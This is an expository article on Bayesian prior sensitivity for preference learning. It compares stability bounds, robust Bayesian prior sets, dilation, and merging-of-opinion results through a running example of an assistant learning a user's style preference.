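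The 2 in the total variation bound is unnecessary, as a short calculation shows. Call the two prior densities π and π̃, and label them so that Z is the larger evidence. Total variation is the sum of all the amounts by which one density exceeds the other. Wherever the first posterior exceeds the second, the excess is

Lπ/Z − Lπ̃/Z̃ ≤ L(π − π̃)/Z ≤ (π − π̃)/Z

because Z̃ is no larger than Z and L is at most 1. Adding up the excesses gives a multiplier of 1 / max(Z, Z̃). The 1% example reaches this limit exactly, so no smaller multiplier of this form can hold for all priors. Sprungk also cites an older result for very small changes: if no single point carries any prior probability, the largest possible multiplier is exactly 1/Z.

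### The Wasserstein proof, step by step

The W1 proof uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality three times. As before, h stands for any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

1. Apply duality to the posteriors. Adding a constant to h changes both averages equally, so pick any point x₀ and require h(x₀) = 0. Then |h(x)| can't exceed the distance from x to x₀, which is at most D. This is where the proof needs a bounded space.
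2. The average of h under the first posterior is (1/Z) ∫ h L π. The posteriors have now disappeared, and what remains is the product hL averaged over the priors. The change in hL between two points x and y is at most |h(x)| × |L(x) − L(y)| + L(y) × |h(x) − h(y)|. Since |h| ≤ D and L ≤ 1, this is at most (1 + D·Lip) times the distance between x and y. Here the proof needs a likelihood with no jumps or unlimited slopes.
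3. Divide hL by 1 + D·Lip to get a function g with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The distance between the posteriors is therefore at most 1 + D·Lip times the largest possible value of |(1/Z) ∫ gπ − (1/Z̃) ∫ gπ̃|.
4. Split that difference into two parts. One part, (1/Z̃) |∫ g(π − π̃)|, comes from the priors' different shapes, and by duality it is at most W1 / Z̃, where W1 is the distance between the priors. The other, |1/Z − 1/Z̃| × |∫ gπ|, comes from their different evidence.
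5. The likelihood is itself a function with Lipschitz constant Lip, so duality gives |Z − Z̃| ≤ Lip × W1. Write m for the average distance from x₀ under the chosen prior. Then |∫ gπ| ≤ m, and the part due to the evidence is at most Lip × m × W1 / (Z Z̃).

Adding the two parts gives the sharper form of Sprungk's theorem:

W1 between posteriors ≤ (1 + D·Lip) / Z̃ × (1 + Lip × m / Z) × W1 between priors

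The point x₀ was arbitrary, so we can choose it to minimize the average distance m. Replacing m with D and using Z ≤ 1 gives the simpler bound with the squares.

A designer who has written down only one prior doesn't know Z̃, but Step 5 implies that every prior within δ of the chosen one has evidence of at least Z − Lip × δ. Substituting this lower bound for min(Z, Z̃) gives a multiplier that depends on the chosen prior alone, if δ is less than Z / Lip. Sprungk calls the stability "local" because the neighborhood in which the bound holds shrinks as the answers become less probable. The total variation bound holds for any δ.

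### What the bound gives for comparisons

Suppose the person has answered once and chosen A. On the probability scale, the likelihood is p. It is at most 1, its slope is 1 everywhere, and p lies between 0 and 1, so D and Lip are both 1. The evidence is the prior mean, which is 0.8 for the optimist and 0.2 for the pessimist. The multiplier is therefore 2² / 0.2², or 100. Since the priors are 0.6 apart, the bound on the distance between the posteriors is 60. This bound is uninformative, because two distributions between 0 and 1 can never be more than 1 apart. The true distance is 0.5.

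The optimist's and pessimist's priors are too far apart to test a theorem about small errors fairly. A better test compares the flat prior, Beta(1,1), with Beta(1.1,1), which leans very slightly towards A. Their means are 0.500 and 0.524, so they are 0.024 apart. After one answer for A, the multiplier is 4 / 0.5², or 16, so the distance between the posteriors can be at most 0.38. This time the bound rules out some distances, but it is still about 35 times the true distance of 0.011.

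Part of that gap arises because the guarantee has to cover every nearby prior. Beta(1.1,1) shifts probability gently across the whole range, and the resulting posterior distance is only 0.45 times the prior distance. The most damaging small change to a flat prior moves a little probability from just below p = 1 up to p = 1, where the likelihood is highest. Differentiating the posterior mean shows that this change produces a posterior distance 2.67 times the prior distance, so even the tightest guarantee needs a multiplier of at least 2.67. The rest of the gap, from 2.67 to 16, comes from the inequalities in the proof. Ley and colleagues avoid this problem by using the full densities of both priors, and their bounds give exactly 0.011 here.

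The guarantee gets worse with more answers, and it worsens fastest when the questions are about unrelated pairs. If both priors treat the two options in each pair alike, and treat the pairs as independent, then each answer has probability ½ and Z = 2^−n after n answers. The factor 1/Z² is then 4^n, or 1,024 after five answers. The other factor, (1 + D·Lip)², also grows. With one unknown probability per pair and straight-line distances, D and Lip are both √n, so this factor is 36 after five answers and the full multiplier is 36,864.

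This growth is partly avoidable when the pairs are independent, because an answer about one pair then doesn't change what the learner believes about another. A designer can apply the theorem to each pair separately, with Z = ½ and a multiplier of 16, however many pairs there are. The huge multiplier applies only to the joint distribution over all five. The pairs can't be treated separately when they share feature weights, as they do in most preference learners, because every answer then affects the same unknowns.

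### Slopes on the reward scale

Most preference learners have a prior over rewards or feature weights, not over p. The likelihood of one comparison is then σ(u), where u is the reward difference and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Its slope, σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)), is largest at u = 0, which gives Lip = ¼. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, u is the sum of each weight times the difference between A and B in that feature. Moving the weights by some amount changes u by at most that amount times the length of the vector of feature differences. The Lipschitz constant in the weights is therefore a quarter of that length, so it is larger when A and B differ more.

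For several answers, the likelihood is a product of logistic functions. None of the factors exceeds 1, so by the product rule the likelihood's Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the constants for the separate answers. It is often much less. If the person gives the same answer to the same question n times, the steepest slope of σ(u)^n is (n / (n + 1))^(n + 1), which is 0.25 for one answer, 0.33 for five, and never more than 1/e, about 0.37. So for comparisons, the evidence and the diameter usually weaken the guarantee more than the slope does.

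The diameter depends on how strong a preference the designer allows. Suppose the reward difference lies between −4 and 4, so that the chance of choosing A is between 2% and 98%, and the prior is symmetric around zero. Then D = 8, Z is about ½, and Sprungk's multiplier after one answer is about 36. If the designer allows differences between −20 and 20, the multiplier rises to 484. It is this large even if the designer considers such extreme preferences almost impossible, because the simple bound depends on the range of rewards, not on how likely the extremes are.

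### Unbounded weights

The usual prior for feature weights is a normal distribution, which puts no limits on the weights. D is then infinite, so Sprungk's W1 theorem doesn't apply. The review *Operator learning meets inverse problems* (2025) describes a W1 estimate that needs one of the two priors to have compact support, meaning that the weights stay within fixed limits. The review notes that this excludes normal priors.

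If the only unknown is a single reward difference, the proof can be repaired to work without a limit on the rewards. D enters in step 2, where |h(x)| multiplies the slope of the likelihood. Far from zero, h may be large, but the slope of the logistic curve falls much faster than h can grow. With x₀ = 0, the slope of hσ never exceeds about 1.1, so 1.1 can replace 1 + D·Lip in the sharper bound. For priors very close to a standard normal, the multiplier after one answer is then about 3.1.

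With two weights this repair fails. Consider two learners who are each 99% sure that both weights are zero. In the remaining 1%, both put the second weight at 1,000, but learner A puts the first weight at 0 and learner B puts it at 0.1. Moving 1% of the probability by 0.1 turns one prior into the other, so the W1 distance between them is 0.001. The person now compares two options that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second, and she picks the option with more of the first feature. That answer is slightly more probable if the first weight is 0.1, so B's probability that the second weight is 1,000 rises from 1% to 1.049%, while A's stays at 1%. Their expected values for the second weight now differ by 0.49, which makes the posteriors at least 490 times as far apart as the priors.

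Replacing 1,000 with larger numbers makes the ratio grow without limit. The same construction works in the tails of a normal prior over two weights, since a normal distribution gives some probability to values beyond any threshold. So no finite multiplier exists in W1 for such a prior, even after one comparison. This is because the comparison gives no information about some directions, and in those directions the weights can be arbitrarily large, so a tiny change in probability can change an average a lot.

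Sprungk proves a weaker guarantee, that if the likelihood is continuous and a sequence of priors approaches the chosen one in W1, then their posteriors approach the chosen prior's posterior. This holds for normal priors too, but it gives no rate of convergence, so a designer can't use it to work out how small δ has to be.

There are two ways to get a rate back. One is to bound the weights, as in Brown and colleagues' Atari system, which considers only weight vectors of length one, so no two are more than 2 apart. The other, which Sprungk suggests, is to count every distance above some limit D as D. The logistic likelihood is still Lipschitz under this capped distance, so the theorem applies. In the example with two learners and a cap of 4, the priors are still 0.001 apart, but the posteriors are only about 0.003 apart. However, the capped distance controls only quantities that vary by a limited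 amount, so the guarantee no longer covers the learners' expected weights, which still differ by 0.49. *Operator learning meets inverse problems* proves local Lipschitz stability under a similar restriction, using the Dudley metric, a distance that considers only functions that are both bounded and Lipschitz. According to the review, the corresponding question for W2, which would also control the spread of the posterior, is still open.

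### Tighter upper bounds

Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, rework Sprungk's results so that the larger evidence appears in the denominator instead of the smaller. Their bound in W1 is

W1 between posteriors ≤ ((1 + D·Lip) × W1 between priors + D × |Z − Z̃|) / max(Z, Z̃)

D now needs to cover only the values that at least one prior allows, not the whole space. The likelihood must be Lipschitz on those values, and its scaled peak of 1 must lie within the range of both priors. Since |Z − Z̃| is at most Lip × W1, the multiplier is at most (1 + 2D·Lip) / max(Z, Z̃). This bound has one fewer power of the evidence and one fewer power of 1 + D·Lip than Sprungk's simple form.

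That makes a large difference when one prior predicted the answers badly. The table applies the bounds to a single answer for A and to five answers, four of them for A. For the five answers, the likelihood p⁴(1 − p) peaks at 0.082, and scaling that peak to 1 raises the Lipschitz constant from 1 to 12.2. The last row follows from the improved total variation bound, 1 / max(Z, Z̃), because W1 never exceeds D times the total variation.

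| | Optimist and pessimist, one answer | Optimist and pessimist, five answers | Beta(1,1) and Beta(1.1,1), one answer | Beta(1,1) and Beta(1.1,1), five answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True W1 between posteriors | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Sprungk, simple form | 60 | 17,400 | 0.38 | 25 |
| Sprungk, sharper form | 2.45 | 246 | 0.14 | 6.1 |
| Cvetković and Lie | 2.25 | 12.6 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
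| Through total variation | 1.09 | 1.29 | 0.067 | 0.081 |

Any entry above 1 gives no information, and none of the bounds is informative for the optimist and the pessimist. For the close priors, the best bound on W1 comes from total variation rather than from the W1 theorems. The total variation bound doesn't depend on the slope of the likelihood, and it works here because the two priors overlap almost completely and D is only 1.

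The W1 theorems are needed when priors are close but don't overlap. Suppose a designer approximates a prior over p by rounding p to three decimal places, so that a computer can handle it as a list. The rounded and unrounded priors are as far apart as possible in total variation, because the rounded prior puts all its probability on 1,001 values to which the unrounded prior gives none. If the prior is flat, they are only 0.00025 apart in W1. Cvetković and Lie's multiplier for the flat prior is 6 after one answer and 62 after all five, so rounding can move the posterior by at most 0.0015 after one answer and 0.016 after all five, which are useful guarantees that total variation can't match.

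In both uses of the multiplier, the designer needed to know the evidence for only one prior, because max(Z, Z̃) is at least Z. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) uses the same idea. One of its theorems fixes a prior and bounds the effect of replacing it with any other prior, not just a nearby one. In total variation, the multiplier is a data-dependent constant divided by Z. A version for W1 holds under additional assumptions.

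### Lower bounds

A loose upper bound leaves open whether the prior really matters. Cvetković and Lie therefore also prove lower bounds, which Sprungk doesn't have. In total variation, the distance between the posteriors is at least

(L_min / Z) × | distance between priors − |Z̃ − Z| / (2Z̃) |

where L_min is the smallest value of the likelihood over everything the two priors allow. This requires a bounded log-likelihood, and on the probability scale comparisons violate that condition: if p can be 0, an answer for A can have probability zero, and the bound shrinks to nothing. On the reward scale it works only if the designer limits the rewards.

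In W1 they have a simple lower bound only for priors that give the answers the same evidence. Take g to be a function that achieves the largest disagreement between the priors. Then

W1 between posteriors ≥ W1 between priors / (Z × the Lipschitz constant of g / L)

For example, after one answer for A, the priors Beta(1,1) and Beta(2,2) have the same evidence, ½, because both have a mean of ½. The priors are 0.0625 apart. If g is |p − ½| − ½, then g divided by the likelihood p has a steepest slope of 4, so the posteriors are at least 0.0625 / (0.5 × 4), or 0.031, apart. The upper bound is 0.25. The true distance is 0.072, so the answer moved the two learners slightly further apart. The designer knows from the lower bound that the choice between these two priors still matters after the answer, which no upper bound could establish.

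More generally, Cvetković and Lie argue that their lower bounds show that a posterior must become more sensitive to its prior as the evidence falls, whereas Sprungk's upper bounds show only that it can. This conclusion is too strong for comparisons. The evidence Z is an average of the likelihood, so it is never less than L_min, and the factor L_min / Z in the total variation bound is never more than 1. As answers accumulate, L_min usually shrinks faster than Z. With five answers about independent pairs, symmetric priors and reward differences between −2 and 2, the factor is about 0.0008. The lower bound is then close to zero, so it doesn't show that the difference between the posteriors grows. Cvetković and Lie say they don't expect their bounds to be tight in general.

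### How close the priors must be

The multipliers determine the largest error in the prior that a guarantee can tolerate. For a flat prior over p and one answer for A, Sprungk's simple W1 bound falls below 1 only if δ is less than 0.05. With Cvetković and Lie's multiplier, the limit is 0.17. After four answers for A and one for B, the limits are about 0.0009 and 0.016. A bound just below 1 is barely useful, and a designer who wants to guarantee that the posterior is within 0.1 needs a prior accurate to 0.0016, even with Cvetković and Lie's multiplier. Replacing Beta(1,1) with Beta(1.1,1), a change too small for most people to justify or object to, already moves the prior by 0.024.

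These guarantees also can't show that answers bring two learners together. Every multiplier here is at least 1 because Z never exceeds 1, so the bound on the distance between the posteriors is never smaller than the distance between the priors. The optimist and the pessimist go from 0.6 apart to 0.3 apart after five answers, but no theorem of this type implies that they get any closer.

The multiplier is closest to 1 when the learner gains very little information from an answer. If the reward difference between two options can only be between −0.1 and 0.1, the person is almost equally likely to choose either. The scaled likelihood is then nearly constant, Z is 0.95, and Cvetković and Lie's multiplier is about 1.25. The posterior stays close to the prior, so a small error in the prior stays small. The multiplier is larger for questions that a designer would want to ask, where the options differ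 greatly and the answers are hard to predict.

In practice, this kind of guarantee is useful for numerical errors, such as those from rounding or from replacing a prior with a large sample from it, provided that the rewards are bounded and the answers are few or unsurprising. The designer can calculate Z from the answers received to see whether the multiplier is 6 or 6,000. The guarantee is of little use when two people disagree about what somebody is likely to want. If both have written down their priors, they can update them on the same answers and measure the distance between the posteriors directly.

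## The range of conclusions over a set of priors

A designer who can't choose between the optimist's prior and the pessimist's could use robust Bayesian analysis, which keeps both, along with any others that seem reasonable. The designer updates each prior on the same answers and reports the lowest and highest values that the posteriors give for the quantity of interest. Suppose the set contains the two learners' priors and every Beta prior between them whose parameters add up to 5. After four answers for A and one for B, the expected value of p lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The probability that the person really prefers B, meaning that p is below 0.5, lies between 2% and 50%.

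The statistician Peter Huber worked out ranges of this kind in a 1973 paper on Choquet capacities, which generalize probabilities and need not add up the way probabilities do. In the 1980s James Berger made them part of a general approach to Bayesian statistics, and Peter Walley built a full theory on sets of probabilities in a 1991 book. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) use a distinction from the philosopher Isaac Levi to separate two reasons for using a set. Probabilities are imprecise if the designer has a single prior in principle but hasn't specified it completely. They are indeterminate if the set is already a complete description of what the designer believes, as Walley allows. More careful questioning can shrink the set only if the probabilities are imprecise.

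### Contaminated priors

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, build a set around one chosen prior π. The designer also picks a share ε, which reflects how much error in π seems possible. The contamination class is then every mixture

(1 − ε)π + εq

where q is another distribution. In the largest version q can be any distribution at all, so with ε = 0.1 the designer stands by π for 90% of the probability and accepts any opinion about the other 10%.

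The posterior probability of an event A has an exact range over this class. Let P(A) be the posterior probability of A under π, and let Z again be the evidence under π, with the likelihood scaled so that its maximum is 1.

1. Under the mixture, the posterior probability of A is ((1 − ε) Z P(A) + εa) / ((1 − ε) Z + εa + εb). Here a is the part of q's evidence that comes from values inside A, and b is the part from values outside it.
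2. This fraction rises when a rises and falls when b rises.
3. The evidence a can't exceed L_in, the highest likelihood inside A, and b can't be less than zero. A contamination that puts all its probability on the best-fitting point inside A achieves both limits, so it gives the highest posterior probability.
4. For the lowest, put all of q on the best-fitting point outside A, where the likelihood is L_out. Then a is zero and b is L_out.

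The range therefore runs from

lowest = (1 − ε) Z P(A) / ((1 − ε) Z + ε L_out)

to

highest = ((1 − ε) Z P(A) + ε L_in) / ((1 − ε) Z + ε L_in)

With a flat prior on p and the same five answers, the posterior is Beta(5,2), which gives a 10.9% probability that she really prefers B. The scaled evidence is 0.407. The scaled likelihood peaks at p = 0.8, outside the event that she prefers B, so L_out is 1. Inside the event, it is highest just below p = 0.5, where it is 0.381. With 10% contamination, the probability that she prefers B ranges from 8.6% to 19.3%.

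For the same case, the total variation theorem for nearby priors bounds the change at 2ε/Z, or 49 percentage points in either direction, so the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, and removing it lowers the bound to 25 points. The bound is also loose because it has to hold for every event, including ones more sensitive to the prior than this one. The exact range for this event, over all priors within 0.1 of the flat one in total variation, is 3.5% to 23.9%.

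The rest of the difference comes from which priors each set contains. Every contaminated prior keeps at least 90% of the flat prior's density everywhere. A prior within 0.1 of the flat prior in total variation can put no probability on an interval of width 0.1, such as the one around p = 0.8 that fits the answers best. Sprungk points out that a prior in the total variation ball can rule out a value that the original prior allows, which a contaminated prior never does. He also notes that the exact range doesn't replace the theorem, because it gives no multiplier for the distance between whole posteriors.

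The same method works for posterior means, although the designer has to search for the point where contamination shifts the mean the most. The flat learner's posterior mean is 0.714, and 10% contamination can move it only within the range 0.69 to 0.75.

Searching a whole class of priors can be slow in larger models. In *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, Gustafson (1996) instead calculates how fast a posterior average changes as the prior starts to change. In the example, each percentage point of contamination initially raises the upper limit by 0.83 percentage points and lowers the lower limit by 0.27. Extending those rates to 10% contamination gives a range of 8.2% to 19.3%, very close to the exact one. Both methods need the evidence Z, which random-walk samplers like the one in Brown and colleagues' Atari system avoid computing.

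### Walley's imprecise beta model

A contamination class needs a starting prior. Walley's imprecise beta model is meant for a designer who has no idea what the person prefers. It uses every prior of the form Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where s is fixed and t, the expected value of p before any answers, can be anything between 0 and 1.

After k answers for A out of n, each posterior mean is (k + st) / (n + s). Letting t approach 0 and then 1 gives the limits

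k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s)

With s = 2 and four answers for A out of five, the posterior mean lies between 4/7 and 6/7, or 0.57 and 0.86. These bounds are the shares of answers for A if s more answers had all gone to B or all gone to A. The width of the range is s / (n + s), so for a given s it depends only on the number of answers, as does the distance between the two learners.

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley extends the model to more than two options, using the example of a bag of marbles of unknown colors. He argues that inferences shouldn't depend on how the analyst divides up the possible outcomes, but with a flat prior they do. Suppose the assistant lets the person pick her favorite from a list, and she picks A four times and B once. If the list contains only A and B, a flat prior gives an expected chance of 5/7 for A. If it also contains a third style that she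 never picks, a flat prior gives 5/8. Walley's limits are 4/7 and 6/7 in both cases.

The designer still has to choose s, and Bernard (2006) describes the two extremes in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. As s approaches zero, the model approaches the Haldane prior and draws conclusions too quickly. After a single answer for A, it assigns probability 1 to her always choosing A. As s grows without limit, the set includes practically every prior, and no number of answers narrows the range of conclusions. For values of s between these extremes, it takes s answers to halve the range's initial width.

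Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2, partly so that the set contains the priors statisticians commonly propose for complete ignorance. For two options, s = 1 is enough to include Beta(½,½), but the flat prior Beta(1,1) requires s = 2.

Significance tests provide another argument for s = 1. A p-value here is the chance of answers at least as favorable to A if the person were indifferent. Its value depends on conventions, such as whether to count results exactly as favorable as the observed one and which rule determined when to stop asking. In Bernard's example of eight successes in ten trials, the usual p-values run from 1.1% to 5.5%. The imprecise beta model with s = 1 gives exactly the same range for the probability that the success rate is below one half. For the five answers about styles A and B, s = 1 gives 3.1% to 18.8%, and s = 2 gives 1.6% to 34.4%.

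If answers can be recorded wrongly, the model's range of posterior means stays 0 to 1 after any number of answers, however rare the errors are. Suppose the app records the opposite of what she chose 1% of the time. Even if p were 0, a recorded answer for A would have a probability of 1%, so no set of answers could rule out p = 0. Walley's set includes priors with nearly all their probability close to 0, and under those priors every recorded answer for A can be explained as an error. It also includes priors with nearly all their probability close to 1, under which every recorded answer against A can be explained the same way. The designer can fix this by limiting t. For example, keeping t between 0.2 and 0.8 with s = 5 gives the set between the pessimist and the optimist.

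### Dilation

New answers can also widen a range. Dilation occurs when the range after an observation contains the whole earlier range and extends beyond it in at least one direction. Wasserman and Seidenfeld use the term only when this would happen for every possible observation.

Suppose the assistant writes both work emails and personal ones. The designer is sure that the person is equally likely to want short or long emails of each kind, but doesn't know whether her two preferences match. The designer therefore considers two priors, one with a 90% chance that they match and the other with a 10% chance. Under both priors, there is a 50% chance that she wants short personal emails. If she then says that she wants short work emails, that probability rises to 90% under the first prior and falls to 10% under the second. If she asks for long work emails instead, the two figures are swapped.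 Either way, the designer goes from an agreed 50% to a range of 10% to 90%.

This seems to conflict with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention a proposal not to collect the information that causes the problem. In a comment published with their paper, Constantinos Goutis replies that dilation reveals uncertainty rather than creating it. The emails support his view, because the designer never knew how the two tastes were related, but that ignorance had no effect on the 50% figure until she answered the question about work.

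Dilation can also happen with a single unknown. Suppose the designer says only that p is equally likely to be below or above 0.5, and the set contains every prior consistent with that. Before any answers, the probability that she really prefers B is 50%. After one answer for A, it can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and after one answer for B, anywhere from 50% to 100%. Wasserman and Seidenfeld study this kind of set with the interval from 0 to 1 divided into equal parts, and find that dilation disappears as the number of parts grows.

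The range over a contamination class can widen too. With a flat prior and 10% contamination, the prior probability that she really prefers B ranges from 45% to 55%. One answer each way widens this to 43% to 57%, and ten answers split evenly widen it to 38% to 62%. This is dilation under Sprungk's definition, which depends only on the answers received, but not under Wasserman and Seidenfeld's, because two answers for A would have moved the range down to between 9% and 19%.

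A density-ratio class avoids dilation. It contains all priors whose density, divided by the chosen prior's density, varies by at most a factor k. Whatever the answers, the posterior odds of any event stay within a factor k of the chosen prior's posterior odds, so the range of the odds can move but never widen on a logarithmic scale. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that, among regular neighborhoods of a flat prior, only density-ratio classes avoid dilation in this way. If k is 1.22, the prior range is again 45% to 55%, but after four answers for A and one for B the posterior range is 9.1% to 13.1%, much narrower than under contamination.

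It is less clear how often dilation affects a question someone cares about. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of this in 1994, and they advised robust Bayesians neither to worry about dilation nor to dismiss it. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) quantified how large the effect can be in several models. A learner with five comparisons is in the short run, and Stewart and Nielsen recall in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that interest in dilation arose partly because short-run behavior often matters more than behavior in the limit.

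### Choosing the set

A designer who couldn't justify one prior now has to justify a set of them. The values 10% for ε and 2 for s are no easier to defend than Beta(1,1), and the results depend heavily on them. For each set, the table gives the range for the probability that she really prefers B, before any answers and after four answers for A and one for B.

| Set of priors | Before any answers | After five answers |
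| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat prior, 10% contamination of any kind | 45% to 55% | 8.6% to 19.3% |
| Flat prior, 10% contamination symmetric about 0.5 with a single peak there | 50% | 10.9% to 14.6% |
| Density ratio to the flat prior varying by up to 1.22 | 45% to 55% | 9.1% to 13.1% |
| Imprecise beta model, s = 1 | 0% to 100% | 3.1% to 18.8% |
| Imprecise beta model, s = 2 | 0% to 100% | 1.6% to 34.4% |
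| Beta priors from the pessimist's to the optimist's | 6% to 94% | 2.0% to 50% |
| Equal probability for each half of the interval | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Equal probability for each quarter | 50% | 1.8% to 52% |
| Equal probability for each tenth | 50% | 6.0% to 19.6% |

Some of the ranges are too wide to be useful, and the problem gets worse with more unknowns. When a model has dozens of feature weights, few weight vectors fit the answers nearly as well as the best one, so the scaled evidence is usually small. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.407 in the contamination example, with everything else unchanged, the range would run from 0.9% to 83%. The range is this wide because the contamination can put all its probability on one weight vector that fits well, while the chosen prior spreads its probability over thousands that fit poorly.

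The priors that produce the extreme values are also hard to believe, a worry Gustafson attributes to John Hartigan and Dennis Lindley. The 19.3% in the first row requires a prior that gives a 10% chance that the person is almost exactly indifferent but leans very slightly towards B. The 8.6% requires one that gives a 10% chance that p is exactly 0.8, the frequency later observed in her answers.

One response is to restrict the contaminations. Berger and Berliner consider two restrictions. The first allows only symmetric contaminations with a single peak, and the second allows only contaminations that leave the whole prior with a single peak. The second row of the table shows the effect of a restriction like the first. A symmetric contamination can't put all its probability on one side of 0.5, so the upper limit falls from 19.3% to 14.6%. This is an improvement if the designer has a reason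 to believe in the symmetry, but a restriction chosen only to narrow the result is as arbitrary as a single prior.

The alternative is to find out more about what the designer believes. *Robust Bayesian Analysis with Epsilon-Contaminated Classes (Unimodal)*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, starts from the view that questioning an expert can realistically produce only a class of priors. The last three rows of the table show what more questioning could achieve. If the designer can say only that p is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it, the probability could still be anywhere from 0 to 1 after five answers. Judging how likely p is to fall in each quarter of its range narrows this to 50 points, and doing the same for tenths narrows it to under 14. But a designer who has no opinion about tenths can't supply these judgements, and inventing them would defeat the purpose of using a set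 of priors.

Finite information doesn't always narrow the range this much. Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan proved results they call Bayesian brittleness. One of them concerns the set of all priors that agree on finitely many facts about the distribution of the data. Sprungk reports that, under mild conditions, as the prior varies over this set, the posterior average of a quantity can still take any value that the quantity itself can take. These results apply to much richer models than one with a single preference probability. In the single-probability example, the range narrows because dividing the interval into tenths limits how much the likelihood can vary within each part.

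Berger and Berliner devote most of their paper to a different option. They use the answers to choose the prior in the set with the highest evidence, then use that prior for the rest of the analysis. In the contamination example, this is the prior with an extra 10% of its probability at p = 0.8. It gives an 8.6% probability that she really prefers B, which is the bottom of the range. This method replaces the range with a single number, but it makes the learner too confident when there are only five answers, because it uses them twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it.

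The better reason to use a set of priors is that it shows which conclusions hold when the prior changes. Given these five answers, she is more likely to prefer A than B under every prior in six of the nine sets in the table. The exceptions are the two sets defined by halves and quarters, and the set between the two learners, which only just fails because the pessimist gives the two preferences equal probability. None of the nine sets supports the stronger claim that the probability of a real preference for B is below 5%, although the optimist alone would put it at 2%. An assistant that needs 95% confidence before it stops offering style B would therefore have to keep asking, whichever of these sets its designer had chosen.

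## Whether more feedback makes the prior matter less

After n answers, the optimist's and pessimist's posteriors are 3/(n + 5) apart in W1, so the gap falls from 0.3 after five answers to 0.12 after twenty. But the multipliers in the stability theorems contain 1/Z, and Z tends to shrink as answers come in. This suggests that a small error in the prior distorts the posterior more after more answers, which Sprungk concedes may seem counterintuitive.

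Two priors fixed in advance usually lead to the same conclusions as more answers come in. But for any given set of answers, there is another prior, very close to the chosen one, for which updating on those answers makes the difference between the two larger.

### How answers wash out a prior

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the merging of opinions. Two learners assign probabilities to everything that an endless series of answers could show, including facts about the long run, such as whether the person chooses A more than 80% of the time. If every event that has probability zero for the first learner also has probability zero for the second, then the second learner is certain that their predictions about all future answers will converge in total variation.

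The optimist and the pessimist meet this condition in both directions, because both priors have a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1. A learner who is certain that p is exactly 0.8 and a learner with a flat prior don't meet it, because a flat prior gives any exact value probability zero. If p really is 0.8, these two will come to agree about her next answer, but they will never agree on whether her long-run share of As is exactly 0.8, so the total variation distance between their predictions of the whole future stays at 1.

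The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the posterior that learners converge on. It has several conditions:

- The unknown has a fixed, finite number of components.
- The model of how answers arise is correct and smooth, and different values of the unknown predict different answers.
- The true value isn't on the edge of the allowed range, and the prior has a continuous, positive density around it.

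The posterior then converges in total variation distance to a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting value. For p, this normal distribution has variance p(1 − p)/n. The normal distribution doesn't depend on the prior, so all learners whose priors meet the conditions end up with nearly the same posterior.

Neither theorem specifies how many answers are enough. After four As in five answers, the normal distribution has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.18, and it puts 13% of its probability on impossible values of p above 1. After 16 As in 20, that figure falls to 1.3%, but the optimist's posterior mean is 0.8 and the pessimist's is still 0.68. If she chooses A every time, the best-fitting p is 1, the variance formula gives zero, and the approximation fails.

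The rate also depends on which distance is used. W1 between the two learners falls like 1/n. Total variation falls only like 1/√n, because the posteriors become narrower as they approach each other, and it is still 0.09 after 1,000 answers.

With infinitely many unknowns, answers may never correct a prior. David Freedman gave an early example in 1963. The data are whole numbers, and the learner doesn't know the probability of any of them. The true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4. Freedman constructed a prior whose support includes this distribution, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of it, yet the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. He also showed that when the number of possible outcomes is finite, the posterior converges to the truth whenever the truth lies in the prior's support.

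Persi Diaconis and Freedman published a more natural example in 1986. A learner measures a quantity repeatedly, knowing only that the errors are symmetric around zero, and puts a standard prior on the unknown distribution of errors. For some true error distributions, the estimates keep moving between two wrong values no matter how many measurements the learner takes.

Freedman's positive result applies to an assistant that asks about styles A and B, because each question has two possible outcomes and there is only one unknown. The result doesn't automatically cover a learner that allows any function from options to rewards. Learners whose predictions have all converged can still infer different values if different reward functions predict the same answers.

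### Local sensitivity

The opposite claim comes from studies of very small changes to a prior. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, define the local sensitivity of a prior P in the direction of another prior Q as

s(P, Q) = lim d(posterior from P, posterior from P_ε) / d(P, P_ε), as ε → 0

where P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ and d is any measure of distance. A sensitivity of 3 means that the answers triple the effect of a tiny change. The overall sensitivity of P is the largest value of s over all the priors Q that the designer is willing to consider.

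If d is total variation and Q can be anything, the overall sensitivity is 1/Z when the likelihood is scaled to a maximum of 1. Diaconis and Freedman derived this in 1986 for a different purpose. For a flat prior and a person who chooses A four times in five, 1/Z is close to √n. The table compares 1/Z with the distances between the two learners after the same answers.

| | 5 answers | 20 answers | 1,000 answers |
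| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W1 between the optimist and the pessimist | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Total variation between the optimist and the pessimist | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Overall sensitivity of a flat prior, in total variation | 2.5 | 4.6 | 32 |

Gustafson and Wasserman show that the overall sensitivity to the prior grows like n^(k/2), where n is the number of answers and k is the number of unknowns. With two feature weights, the sensitivity eventually doubles whenever the number of answers doubles.

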